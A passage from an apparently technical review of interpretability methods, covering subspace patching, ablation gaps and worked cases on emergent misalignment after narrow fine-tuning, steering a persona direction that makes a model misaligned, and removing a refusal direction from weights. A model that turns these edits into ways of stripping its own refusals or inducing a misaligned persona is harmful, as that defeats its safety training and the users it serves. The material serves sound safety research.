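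This result depends on the vector's length. A patch along a direction needs a unit vector, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one restores the full effect. Rescaling therefore makes the loss smaller, although the reply states that it would make it larger. The test still cannot tell the two candidates apart in this example, because rescaling also restores the illusory direction's full effect. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the genuine one. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction matters once the ignored part is removed. The test should be more informative for a real MLP, whose output matrix responds to up to 768 dimensions.

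Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer. The conference version of their study, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), adds that the illusion seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Geiger is an author of both the conference version and the reply by Wu and colleagues.

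The deeper disagreement is about what to call a direction that has an effect only under intervention. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two real subspaces whose effects cancel. They think this is unlikely to be common, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. The dispute matters less for localisation, because both sides agree that this MLP contributes little or nothing to the task on ordinary inputs, and patching the whole MLP shows this without a search for a direction.

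### How the training objective inflates the effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied this kind of search, called distributed alignment search. Its usual loss is cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable. The loss therefore rewards effects larger than that of the whole activation, which moves the search towards the top eigenvector of M.

They first tested this on the output of the last layer at the last token. The next-token prediction depends only on this activation, so patching all of it has exactly the same effect, T, as changing the input. Across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, patching some single direction could have an effect larger than T in 1,124 combinations of model and task. Patching the learned direction did so in 1,096 of them, with a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model.

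Changing only the loss removed most of this excess. Starting from the same initial directions, minimising the squared error between the effect and T gave effects that differed from T by a median of 3.0 per cent. The possible excess depends on the angle θ between the gradient and the average activation change. When all pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of the whole. At the median angle of 79.7°, this factor is 3.3.

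Inside the network, they tested 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. Patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation in 16,489 of them. For the verb of the film review, at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effect was 0.86T for the learned direction and 0.09T for the whole activation. When they froze the later attention patterns at their base-run values, the learned direction's effect also fell to 0.09T, so most of its effect had come from making later layers pay more attention to the verb.

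When the search used a squared-error loss with the local effect of the whole activation as its target, the learned effects inside the network followed that target closely (slope 0.91). This is not surprising, since optimising for a target value usually gets close to it. But it shows that searches at the same site can produce quite different effects depending on the objective, so the size of a learned effect is weak evidence about what the model does there.

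Even an untrained direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation. Summed over the sites, excluding one set of tasks, the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of the whole activation and the average gradient had 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. The difference of means is therefore a safer default than an optimised direction when the size of the effect matters.

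The risk may be greater for a subspace optimised for removal, because Δ is then the entire activation. Suppose that h has length 100 and is at right angles to w, so setting h to zero has no first-order effect. Removing only the best direction still has an effect of 50‖w‖, by the formula for a single pair. Replacing the component with its average shortens Δ and so reduces the possible excess. The first-order approximation is also less accurate for edits as large as setting h to zero.

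Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a three-step check. The researcher first patches the whole activation at the same site, alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and uses the larger contribution as the reference. The researcher then reports the learned effect as a ratio to this reference and attributes any excess to the choice of direction. Third, if the reference is not above zero, the researcher does not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend repeating the measurement with attention frozen. The check concerns only the size of an effect, as they acknowledge, so the toy network's illusory direction would pass it.

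### Comparing part, complement and whole after fine-tuning

Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test ablations, so their figures do not carry over to fine-tuned models, but the same comparison works for them with four runs on each input. Let h₀ be the starting model's activation at the chosen layer and h the fine-tuned model's, with Δ = h − h₀. Every run uses the fine-tuned model's later layers and a continuous score, such as a logit difference.

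- F₀ is the score with h₀, so the change up to this layer is gone.
- F_part is the score with h₀ + PΔ, which keeps only the part of the change in the subspace.
- F_comp is the score with h₀ + (I − P)Δ, which removes that part.
- F is the score with h, the intact fine-tuned model.

The effect of the whole is F − F₀, which leaves out whatever fine-tuning did in later layers. The part's effect is F_part − F₀ and the complement's is F_comp − F₀. The gap is the effect of the whole minus the sum of the other two:

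gap = F − F_part − F_comp + F₀.

Removing the part lowers the score by F − F_comp, while adding it alone, as in the keep-only test, raises the score by F_part − F₀. The gap also equals the drop minus the rise, so the two tests agree on how much the subspace contributes only if the effects add up.

Suppose that F₀ = −2 and F = 4, so the effect of the whole is 6.

| Part alone | Complement alone | Gap | Loss when the part is removed | Likely reading |
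|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | The subspace carries most of the effect |
| 9 | −3 | 0 | 9 | The complement pushes back, and the choice of direction inflates the part |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | The two parts strengthen each other |
| 5 | 5 | −4 | 1 | The two parts overlap, or the score saturates |

The last two rows are continuous versions of conjunction and redundancy. In the third row, the subspace appears to account for five sixths of the effect when measured by removal, but one sixth when measured by keep-only. Averaging the two estimates gives 3 for each part. These averages always add up to the whole effect, but they hide the interaction, so the gap between the two estimates should be reported too.

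A non-zero gap can reflect either a real interaction between the parts or curvature in the score. Gemma-2 passes its final raw scores o through 30·tanh(o/30), which keeps them below 30. If the part and the complement each add 20 to an uncapped score of zero, either one alone gives 17.5 and both together give 26.1. The gap is −8.9, even though the two effects add exactly before the cap. Measuring the scores before the cap would remove this gap.

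When the change Δ between the two activations is fairly small, Tanyel and Ayvaz's error formula approximates the effect of adding v by w·v + ½vᵀH(v − Δ), where w and H contain the first and second derivatives of the score at the midpoint between the activations. The effect of the whole change is then w·Δ, while the separate effects of its part in the subspace, p = PΔ, and its part in the complement, q = (I − P)Δ, add up to w·Δ − pᵀHq. The gap is therefore about pᵀHq, which depends on curvature that links the subspace to its complement but not on curvature within the subspace alone.

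Gaps of opposite sign can cancel when averaged across inputs, so the researcher should compute the gap for each input and report the spread as well as the average. Cancellation also limits how far Tanyel and Ayvaz's evidence for additivity extends. Many of their test sets contain every pair in both directions, which makes the second-order terms at the last layer cancel in the average. A comparison between a starting model and its fine-tuned version runs in only one direction, so it lacks this cancellation.

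### Where the first-order result stops applying

For whole activations, the first-order estimate was accurate. At the last layer, its median error was 0.05 to 3.8 per cent of the true effect, depending on the model, and inside the network it was typically 1 to 3 per cent too high. It was less reliable for learned directions inside the network. At 4,894 of the 18,221 sites, at least one learned direction had a larger effect than the first-order result allows.

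Attention explains most of these cases, since freezing it removed 85 per cent of the learned directions' effect in them. An attention weight of 0.01 stays small until the underlying score rises by about log(1/0.01) = 4.6, and then it grows quickly. A gradient taken before that point therefore predicts almost no effect. The cap on Gemma-2's scores also causes exceptions. In Gemma-2-9B, the largest effect of a single direction exceeded the first-order maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none after Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the cap.

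Ablations are often much larger than these patches. A subspace patch never moves an activation further than the distance between two activations that the model produces. An uncentred keep-only test can shrink an activation from length 100 to length 5, and renormalisation then amplifies what remains. The effects of a subspace and its complement may still add up after such an edit, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

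To check whether the change is small enough, the researcher can repeat the four runs with sΔ in place of Δ, for s = ¼, ½ and 1. If second-order curvature causes the gap, halving s should cut the gap to about a quarter of its size and the effect of the whole change to about half. A gap that appears only near s = 1 suggests a threshold, and the first-order shares are then a poor guide to the full-strength ablation.

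The theorem also covers only edits at a single layer, although these can be at several tokens. When researchers project a direction out at every layer, each edit changes the activations that the next one acts on. They can still compute a gap from the four scores if they apply the same projector and its complement at every layer, but some of the gap may then come from the edits interfering with each other.

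## Activations or weights, during training or afterwards: emergent misalignment as a worked case

The ablations in the previous sections mostly edit a finished model's activations. Researchers can also edit its weights, or apply a projection throughout fine-tuning so that the model has to learn without the subspace. In July 2026, Nadaf tried all of these on one subspace of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 48 layers and a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. One intervention removed the behaviour completely, another removed about a third of it, and others had almost no effect.

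Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Nadaf suspected that a model already represents what kind of author is writing, and that narrow fine-tuning shifts this representation for every topic.

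### Extracting the subspace before any fine-tuning

Nadaf first had the untouched model answer each question under a neutral system prompt. The model then read its answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. For each question and layer, Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer's tokens in each reading and subtracted one average from the other. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference cannot reflect its wording, but it can reflect other differences between the prompts, such as their length.

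Nadaf fitted a rank-4 subspace to each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code), using 12 questions per domain. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513 on the measure from the third section, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, so a high overlap alone doesn't identify a persona. But the shared persona and style subspaces had an overlap of only 0.182, so they are mostly different.

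For the interventions, Nadaf fitted a separate subspace of up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and saved all three before fine-tuning. Their effects therefore can't result from a search for directions that produce those effects, which was the problem with the optimised directions in the previous section.

### Judging misalignment

In the main experiments, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice with LoRA, using three random seeds. Each model then answered 83 prompts several times, and a larger Qwen model scored the answers using the thresholds described in the second section. Nadaf excluded answers about finance because bad financial advice would only show that the model had learned the behaviour it was trained on, not that misalignment had spread to other topics.

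Small differences between rates mean little, because the judge gave more than four fifths of the ordinary fine-tuned model's answers a score of exactly 20, just below the cutoff for misalignment, or 30, at the cutoff. In a separate experiment, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version, so the original contrast did not appear.

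The judge can still detect large effects. The table gives Nadaf's main results, and its last column shows the share of on-topic answers that still displayed the narrow behaviour.

| Intervention | When it acted | Misaligned answers | Comparison | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project the subspace out of the activations | Throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without projection, 27.5% with a random subspace | 0.000, against 0.902 |
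| Project the subspace out of the activations | While a finished model wrote answers | 17.7% | 27.9% without projection, 28.2% with a random subspace | No score |
| Project the subspace out of the weight gradient | Throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without projection | 0.819, against 0.801 |
| Keep only the part of the weight gradient in the subspace | Throughout fine-tuning | 11.5% | 26.7% with the full gradient | 0.507, against 0.801 |
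| Add the subspace's main direction to the untouched model | While the model wrote answers | Up to 45.4% | 0.0% with a random direction at the same strength | No narrow task |

### Removing the subspace during training and afterwards

In the first experiment, Nadaf replaced h with (I − P)h at layers 18, 24 and 30, at every token and every training step. Later layers never received the component in the subspace. The projection also acted on the gradient in the backward pass, so earlier layers received no gradient through the removed directions.

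Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the 0.0 per cent (none of 2,100 answers) comes from a model running normally, with weights that had adapted to working without the subspace. The average coherence score rose from 86 to 96. The misalignment rate was also zero at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. After a second pass through the data it was 0.024 per cent, compared with 25.3 per cent without the projection.

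Applying the projection to an already misaligned model removed only 36 per cent of its misalignment, with a 95 per cent interval of 17 to 52. Nadaf suggests that the finished model may also express misalignment by other routes, or that projecting at generation time may be a weaker operation. Another result gives the first explanation some support. After the same projection, a model whose misalignment came from a single steering direction gave no misaligned answers out of 2,800. However, the results table gives no misalignment rate for that model without the projection, so it's unclear how much there was to remove.

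A projection after training deletes part of what the model learned, while a projection during training changes what the model learns. If the behaviour doesn't appear in the second case, that doesn't show that the behaviour needs the subspace. Suppose a model gives reckless advice whenever a + b is at least 2, where a is the component along a persona direction and b is a contribution from the complement. The untouched model has a = −3, because it writes as a careful author, and b = 0.

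| Situation | a | b | a + b | Reckless advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | −3 | 0 | −3 | No |
| Fine-tuning with the projection on | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| The same weights with the projection off | −3 | 2 | −1 | No |

This model has learned the behaviour entirely in the complement of the subspace. Turning off the projection brings back the careful component, which hides the behaviour. Nadaf checked that the untouched model's activations have a sizeable component in the subspace, but the check ignored the sign, so it doesn't show whether that component points towards carefulness. Generating answers with the projection left on would help settle the question.

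There is some evidence that this sort of compensation happens. Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt, who subtracted a persona direction from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent, although they used only one seed per condition. They attribute the rise to the optimiser compensating for the subtraction. They also ran the projection at two other model sizes, and misalignment fell in both.

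### The narrow behaviour and the controls

The projection during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour, which fell by 90.2 percentage points. Nadaf had set a limit of 5 points in advance. The model may have lost a misaligned disposition, the ability to adopt any bad character, or everything it learned from fine-tuning. Giving reckless financial advice is arguably a small part of being broadly reckless, in which case no intervention could remove the broad recklessness and fully preserve the reckless financial advice.

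The result is harder to interpret because both measures depend on alignment scores. An on-topic answer counted as showing the narrow behaviour if its alignment score was below 50, and an off-topic answer counted as misaligned if its score was below 30, so anything that raises alignment scores across the board will push both measures to zero. A harmless medical fine-tune kept its narrow behaviour perfectly under the same projection, but there high alignment scores counted as showing the behaviour, so they guaranteed that result too. Nadaf had a set of prompts asking the model to write villains or explain malware, which could have shown whether the projection removed the narrow behaviour or only raised the scores, but did not use it on this model.

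The random control is weak for the reason given in the section on norm and variance, and Nadaf did not run a control matched to how heavily the model uses the persona subspace. The three training seeds also shared a single random subspace, and with one draw the formula from that section gives a p-value of at least 1/2, however large the gap. The gap between 0.0 and 27.5 per cent makes it very unlikely that the persona subspace is an ordinary random one, but the persona subspace may not be unusual among subspaces that the model uses heavily.

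Nadaf ruled out one alternative explanation, that the projection worked by weakening the model's default assistant character. The persona subspace resembles the direction that marks this character, with an average cosine of 0.565, but removing that direction from the subspace before projecting still gave 0.0 per cent.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

A similar method has preserved the narrow skill. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned models on insecure code. They found candidate directions using sparse autoencoders or the principal components of the change in activations, and read the texts that activated each direction most strongly. They chose the directions that seemed to represent misaligned concepts, such as crime, violence or secrets, then repeated the fine-tuning while projecting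 those directions out.

Projecting out chosen principal components reduced misalignment eighteenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, and the models could still write insecure code. Less learning doesn't explain the result, because models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned at the same level of insecure coding. Projecting out random directions or the largest principal components reduced misalignment less than projecting out the chosen ones. The largest components are a much better control than a random subspace because much of the activation change lies along them.

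This suggests that a projection during training need not destroy the narrow skill, but the comparison with Nadaf's result isn't exact. Writing insecure code may be easier to separate from a bad character than giving reckless advice. The directions also came from a model that was already misaligned, whereas Nadaf extracted the subspace before fine-tuning. The method therefore gives weaker evidence than Nadaf's that the structure existed before fine-tuning, but better evidence that broad misalignment can be separated from a narrow skill.

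The researchers also tested the method, with mixed results, on models trained on multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue always agreed with the right answer. In some cases, it raised accuracy from near 0 to near 100 per cent when the cue pointed the wrong way. It failed on a task that required distinguishing subject–verb agreement questions from pronoun questions, because the researchers could not find separate directions for the two. They also warn that a subspace may be "leaky", so that the model learns the unwanted concept outside it.

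A reader of their post noted that research on persona vectors gets a similar result by adding the unwanted directions during training. The example with a and b can explain both results. If the untouched model has a = −3, projecting the direction out raises a to 0, and adding the direction also raises a. Either way, training puts less pressure on the weights to change a.

### Why the weight gradient gave a different answer

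For the gradient experiments, Nadaf trained LoRA updates only on the matrices that write to the residual stream. LoRA's factor B holds the directions in which an update writes, so at every step Nadaf replaced the gradient of B, ∇B, with (I − UUᵀ)∇B, where U combined the directions from the three layers (at most 12). This stops the update from learning to write into the subspace, but the model can still use the subspace.

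Fine-tuning can still change the activations in the subspace indirectly. Suppose it makes layer 20 write 1 unit along a direction v at right angles to the subspace. If the original weights of layer 22 respond to v by writing 2 units along a persona direction u in the subspace, the stream at layer 24 gains a component of 2 along u. Projecting the activations at layer 24 removes this component, but the gradient filter does not prevent it, because no weight change writes along u.

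This fits another of Nadaf's measurements. In published models fine-tuned on bad advice, about 0.3 per cent of the weight change's squared size was in the part that writes into the 12 persona directions. A random 12-dimensional subspace would hold 0.23 per cent (12/5,120). Since so little of the weight change writes into the persona subspace, filtering that subspace out of the gradient could be expected to make little difference.

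Adila and colleagues describe a related difference between editing weights and editing activations. A layer's output can be written as x + WF(x), where x is the incoming stream and F(x) is the activity of the layer's neurons. Changing W alters only what this layer adds, whereas projecting a direction out of the output also removes what earlier layers added along it. In a Llama model, MLP outputs were only 40 to 70 per cent as large as the full output of their blocks.

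The opposite filter, which kept only the part of the gradient in the persona subspace, still produced 11.5 per cent misalignment and about 60 per cent of the usual narrow behaviour. Training can therefore cause misalignment by writing directly into the subspace, though ordinary fine-tuning mainly causes it another way. In the second section's table, this result is closest to redundancy, because the behaviour persists after removal and partly persists under the keep-only test.

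The weight change does concentrate elsewhere. Nadaf built a rank-8 subspace from the directions in which three published fine-tunes wrote. A new fine-tune put 17.1 per cent of the squared size of its B factors there, about a hundred times the 0.16 per cent expected by chance. When Nadaf barred the update from this subspace during training, the share fell to 0.08 per cent, but misaligned answers fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent. The continuous measure fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 when a random subspace was barred, with one training run per condition. So where the weight change concentrates is again a poor guide to what the behaviour needs. The ability to write bad characters dropped far more, from a score of 9.31 to 3.50.

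### Editing the weights after training

Nadaf also tried three edits of the form W → (I − UUᵀ)W without further training, and measured their effects with log-probability margins instead of judged answers.

One edit subtracted the persona part of the weight change from three published misaligned models. It never reduced broad misalignment selectively, but this failure would be expected because that part is only 0.3 per cent of the change. The next section explains how to split a weight change into parts. A second edit, to the untouched model, removed a direction meant to represent a standing misaligned disposition but not the ability to portray bad characters. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23 nats and the score for portraying bad characters fell by 0.46, but the test was too small to show whether this difference was real.

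The last edit removed the persona directions from the six writing matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the untouched model. Nadaf then repeated the extraction on the edited model, and about 97 per cent of the newly extracted direction lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. Nadaf describes the direction as having "re-formed", but the model didn't relearn it, because no training took place. The other 90 of the model's 96 attention and MLP matrices that write to the residual stream could still write the direction. The result shows that the edit was incomplete, but not whether removing the direction from every writing matrix would work.

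Nadaf also added the persona direction to the edited model's activations. Misalignment began to rise at the same strength as in the unedited model, 0.15, and rose 1.21 times as steeply. An added direction bypasses the edited matrices and acts directly on the later layers that read it, and the edit left most of those layers' weights unchanged. The test shows that the edit suppressed a source of the direction without removing the model's ability to respond to it, but it doesn't measure how easily fine-tuning would make the edited model misaligned.

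None of this rules out weight edits in general. All three used the persona directions found in the activations, and Nadaf never removed the rank-8 subspace of the weight change from a finished model.

### Adding the direction to an untouched model

To test whether the direction can produce misalignment, Nadaf added it at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the model that had not been fine-tuned. The strength α is a fraction of the typical activation length at each layer.

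| α | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers | Misaligned with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

The fall at 0.50 happened because few answers were still coherent. Of those that were, 87 per cent were misaligned. The percentages also depend on how the answers are counted. Averaging over answers instead of prompts, and including answers about the excluded topics, gives 58.3 per cent at 0.30.

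Adding one direction per layer is therefore enough to make this model broadly misaligned. The random direction is also a fairer control here than in the removal test, because both added vectors have the same length. However, adding a direction is a weaker test than keep-only, and the added vectors are large, at up to 30 per cent of the typical activation length. To learn whether fine-tuning works the same way, a researcher would need to measure how far fine-tuning moves activations along this direction and add that amount.

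By the definition in the first section, the finished model's misalignment is not localised in this subspace, because removing the subspace leaves about two thirds of the misalignment. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the subspace strongly affects whether misalignment develops, and that pushing the model along it can produce misalignment. Nadaf reaches a similar conclusion about the removal tests. The evidence also comes from only one model, at one size, fine-tuned with LoRA.

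### When training puts a concept back

A projection during training leaves the model free to store the same information elsewhere. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, analyse this in a small linear network. Its input x consists of useful features and one unwanted feature x•. The network computes z = Wx, applies a fixed projection P that removes the directions encoding x•, and predicts ŷ = w·Pz. Let δ be the prediction error, and let W• be the column of W that reads the unwanted feature. During training this column changes as

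dW•/dt = −(Pw) E(δx•),

where E is the average over inputs. The change always lies along Pw, the part of the output weights that survives the projection. The old encoding stays frozen, while a new one grows in a direction that the output already reads. It starts to grow at once, because right after the projection the error still correlates with the missing feature.

For example, suppose z has two entries, P deletes the first, and w = (1, 1), so Pw = (0, 1). The unwanted feature is independent of the others, has variance 1 and is originally stored in the first entry. The best prediction gives it a weight of 0.5. Right after the projection its effective weight is 0, so E(δx•) = −0.5. With a step size of 0.1 and w held fixed, the second entry of W• grows to 0.05, then to 0.095, and approaches 0.5, so the network recovers its use of the feature with the projection still in place.

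The obvious remedy, refitting the projection during training, did not remove the feature when Fel and colleagues tried it in a small residual network with non-linear layers. When the refits were at least 20 steps apart, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between them. When they were at most 10 steps apart, a linear probe found almost nothing (R² of at most 0.014), but a non-linear probe recovered the feature almost perfectly (R² of 0.99). The network's accuracy was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806 and well above the 0.652 achievable without the feature. The feature had moved into products with other features, where a linear projection can't remove it. They ran this experiment with one seed.

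They found the same patterns in a larger image model that classified birds whose backgrounds always matched their species. When they penalised the model's use of one fixed background direction, the encoding of the background shifted away from that direction. When they used LEACE to remove linear information about the background at the ninth layer, a refitted linear probe scored an AUROC of only 0.59, but a non-linear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes could read the background again within the next two layers.

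Given the toy network's result, it is unclear why misalignment didn't return in Nadaf's experiment, even after a second pass. Perhaps a few hundred training steps weren't enough, or rebuilding a general persona would have done little to reduce the training loss. The model may also have learned another route, which the return of the original component hid at test time. Nadaf cites two softer methods that penalised the unwanted features instead of projecting them out, and in both the model learned a way around the penalty.

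The toy result also means that a concept isn't necessarily distributed just because it comes back when projected out during training. It may have occupied one direction until the projection caused the optimiser to move it.

### Behaviour that returns while the edit stays in place

Training can also restore a behaviour after a researcher has edited the weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested this in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They found a refusal direction d and removed all or part of it from the matrices that write to the residual stream, which lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 0.90 to 0.06. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data.

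After 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning, the refusal rate rose to 0.61, so the edit lost 69 per cent of its effect on average. Only about 0.1 per cent of the training examples were refusals. The loss ranged from 44 per cent in Llama-3-8B to complete reversal of the edit in SOLAR-10.7B. After reinforcement learning on human preferences, the edit lost only 2 per cent of its effect. The two methods used different data, so this doesn't show that one inherently preserves the edit better than the other.

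Glass and colleagues then measured how much of the weight edit the training had undone. The row vector dᵀW shows how strongly a matrix writes along d, and they computed

ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖),

where W_orig, W_steer and W_ft are the weights before the edit, after it, and after the later fine-tuning. A value of 0 means the edit is intact and 1 means the original strength is back. The average across all 20 runs, which also included edits that made answers shorter, was 0.004. For refusal after supervised fine-tuning it was 0.010. The runs in which behaviour recovered most were not reliably those in which more of the edit had disappeared (correlation 0.23, p = 0.32).

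They conclude that the models recovered by working around the edit. That is the most natural reading, but a small ρ doesn't prove that the direction d played no part. For an input x, a matrix W writes dᵀW·x along d, which depends on the angle between dᵀW and x as well as on the length of dᵀW. Suppose the original row dᵀW has length 10 and a cosine of 0.05 with a typical harmful request, so for an x of length 1 it writes 0.5. If fine-tuning adds a row of length 0.1 with a cosine of 0.8, that row writes 0.08. Then ρ is 0.01, but 16 per cent of the original signal is back. Fine-tuning did change the matrices 2.9 times as much along d as along random directions, mostly in patterns unlike the original one.

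Glass and colleagues did not trace the new route or test whether d still controls refusal. It would help to compare h·d on harmful requests in the original, edited and recovered models, and to project d out of the recovered model's activations at every layer. If refusal survives that projection, the recovered model refuses by a route outside d, and the earlier localisation result no longer applies to it.

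## Splitting the weight change of a fine-tuned model: medical specialisation as a worked case

Nadaf's weight edits removed directions that came from activations. A researcher can also start from the weight change itself, ΔW, split it into parts, and test which parts produce the new behaviour. The parts may be layer types, individual layers, singular directions, or the components of ΔW inside and outside a subspace.

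### Adding a part and rolling a part back

The weight change can be split as ΔW = ΔW_S + ΔW_R, where S is the part under test and R is the rest. A keep-only test of the change adds ΔW_S to the starting model, giving W₀ + ΔW_S. A removal test, or rollback, subtracts ΔW_S from the fine-tuned model, giving W − ΔW_S. Unlike a keep-only projection of activations, adding ΔW_S leaves the starting model's weights in place, so the model can still read a question and format an answer. If the behaviour doesn't appear, general damage is therefore a less likely explanation.

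Since W = W₀ + ΔW_S + ΔW_R, rolling back S gives the same model as adding only R to the starting model, W₀ + ΔW_R. The four tests, rolling back or adding each part, therefore produce only two different models.

Adding and rollback can give the same part quite different shares of the behaviour, because weights in successive layers multiply. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two weights, and fine-tuning raises each from 1 to 2. The output rises from 1 to 4. Adding the change to only one weight raises the output from 1 to 2, which is a third of the full gain of 3. Rolling back only that weight lowers the output from 4 to 2, which is two thirds of the gain.

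### Two medical models

*Beyond Endpoint Gains*, published in August 2026, applies both tests to two pairs of open models. Google's MedGemma-4B is a medical version of Gemma-3-4B, and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B is a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers scored each model on 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions and expressed the result as retention:

Ret(W) = (m(W) − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

Here m(W) is the accuracy of a model with weights W, m₀ is the starting model's accuracy and m₁ is the specialist's. Retention is 0 if a model does no better than the starting model, 1 if it matches the specialist and above 1 if it beats the specialist. Gemma scored 49.8 per cent and MedGemma 58.2, a gain of about 153 questions, so 0.1 of retention is about 15 questions. HuatuoGPT gained only about 82 questions over Qwen, so its retention figures are noisier.

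The researchers split the weight change, ΔW, in the attention and MLP matrices of the decoder, the part of the model that processes text. For controls, they drew random sets of matrices from the same weight change. Ten sets matched the MLP part in number of parameters, and ten matched it in update energy, the sum of the squared entries of ΔW.

| Model | Retention, Gemma to MedGemma | Retention, Qwen to HuatuoGPT |
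|---|---|---|
| Full decoder change added | 0.974 | 1.183 |
| MLP change alone added | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random matrices added, equal parameter count | 0.814 | 1.115 |
| Random matrices added, equal update energy | 0.563 | 1.098 |
| MLP change rolled back | 0.359 | 0.293 |
| Attention change rolled back | 0.699 | 0.756 |

The first row shows that the decoder matrices account for nearly all of the medical gain in both pairs. Without this result, testing parts of these matrices would mean little, because the gain could come from weights the researchers had left out, such as the embeddings.

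### Why the MLP layers look like the location

Without the two control rows, the MLP layers seem to hold most of the medical skill. In the Gemma pair, the MLP change alone produces 70 per cent of the gain. Rolling it back leaves only 36 per cent of the gain, while rolling back the attention change leaves 70 per cent. Earlier research suggests that MLP layers store much of a model's factual knowledge, which makes the result plausible.

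Adding the MLP change and rolling back the attention change produce the same weights, which is why 0.699 appears twice for Gemma. The MLP layers also hold 83.3 per cent of the decoder's matrix parameters and 65.0 per cent of the update energy. Random sets with as many parameters as the MLP layers did better than those layers, while random sets with as much update energy did worse.

The two controls disagree because fine-tuning changed Gemma's attention matrices a lot for their size. These matrices hold 16.7 per cent of the parameters but 35.0 per cent of the energy. A random set that matches the MLP layers' parameter count will usually include some attention matrices, and so have more energy than the MLP layers. A random set that matches the MLP layers' energy will usually have fewer parameters.

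The researchers also ran controls for a mixed part, made up of the attention matrices and the MLP matrices that write to the residual stream. The table lists all six sets of Gemma controls in order of size.

| Random sets matched to | Share of the decoder's total | Average retention | Standard deviation over draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of matrices in the MLP part | 43% | 0.437 | 0.077 |
| Energy of the mixed part | 44% | 0.416 | 0.151 |
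| Parameters of the mixed part | 44% | 0.417 | 0.086 |
| Energy of the MLP part | 65% | 0.563 | 0.100 |
| Number of matrices in the mixed part | 71% | 0.703 | 0.112 |
| Parameters of the MLP part | 83% | 0.814 | 0.067 |

Random sets retain, on average, close to the share of the change they contain, whichever quantity the rule matches. The MLP layers have 65 per cent of the energy and 83 per cent of the parameters. Their retention of 0.699 lies between the averages for random sets of those two sizes, so their size alone could explain the result. Size could also explain the retention of 0.359 for the attention change alone, which has 35 per cent of the energy, although the researchers ran no control of that size.

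The spread between draws also indicates how concentrated the gain is. If one matrix carried the whole gain, a random 43 per cent of the matrices would retain either all of it or none, and the standard deviation would be about 0.5. If n matrices contributed equally and their effects added up, the standard deviation would be about √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the share drawn. The six observed standard deviations correspond to between 11 and 41 equal contributors. This estimate is rough because the effects do not simply add, but it suggests that the gain is unlikely to depend on only a handful of matrices.

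In the Qwen pair, the MLP layers hold 87.4 per cent of the parameters and 87.8 per cent of the energy, so controls matched on parameters are nearly the same as controls matched on energy. The MLP retention of 1.024 equalled the lowest of the ten draws matched on parameters and was below all ten matched on energy. However, any set with 87.4 per cent of the parameters must contain at least 86 per cent of the MLP parameters, so these comparisons show only that replacing some MLP matrices with attention matrices does no harm. They do not show that the MLP layers are unimportant.

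One discrepancy limits how precisely the Qwen figures can be interpreted. Adding the MLP change and rolling back the attention change should again produce the same weights, but retention was 1.024 in one case and 0.756 in the other, a difference of about 22 questions. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps the rollback runs started from the released HuatuoGPT, which may also differ from Qwen in weights outside the decoder matrices.

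### Strength and overlap

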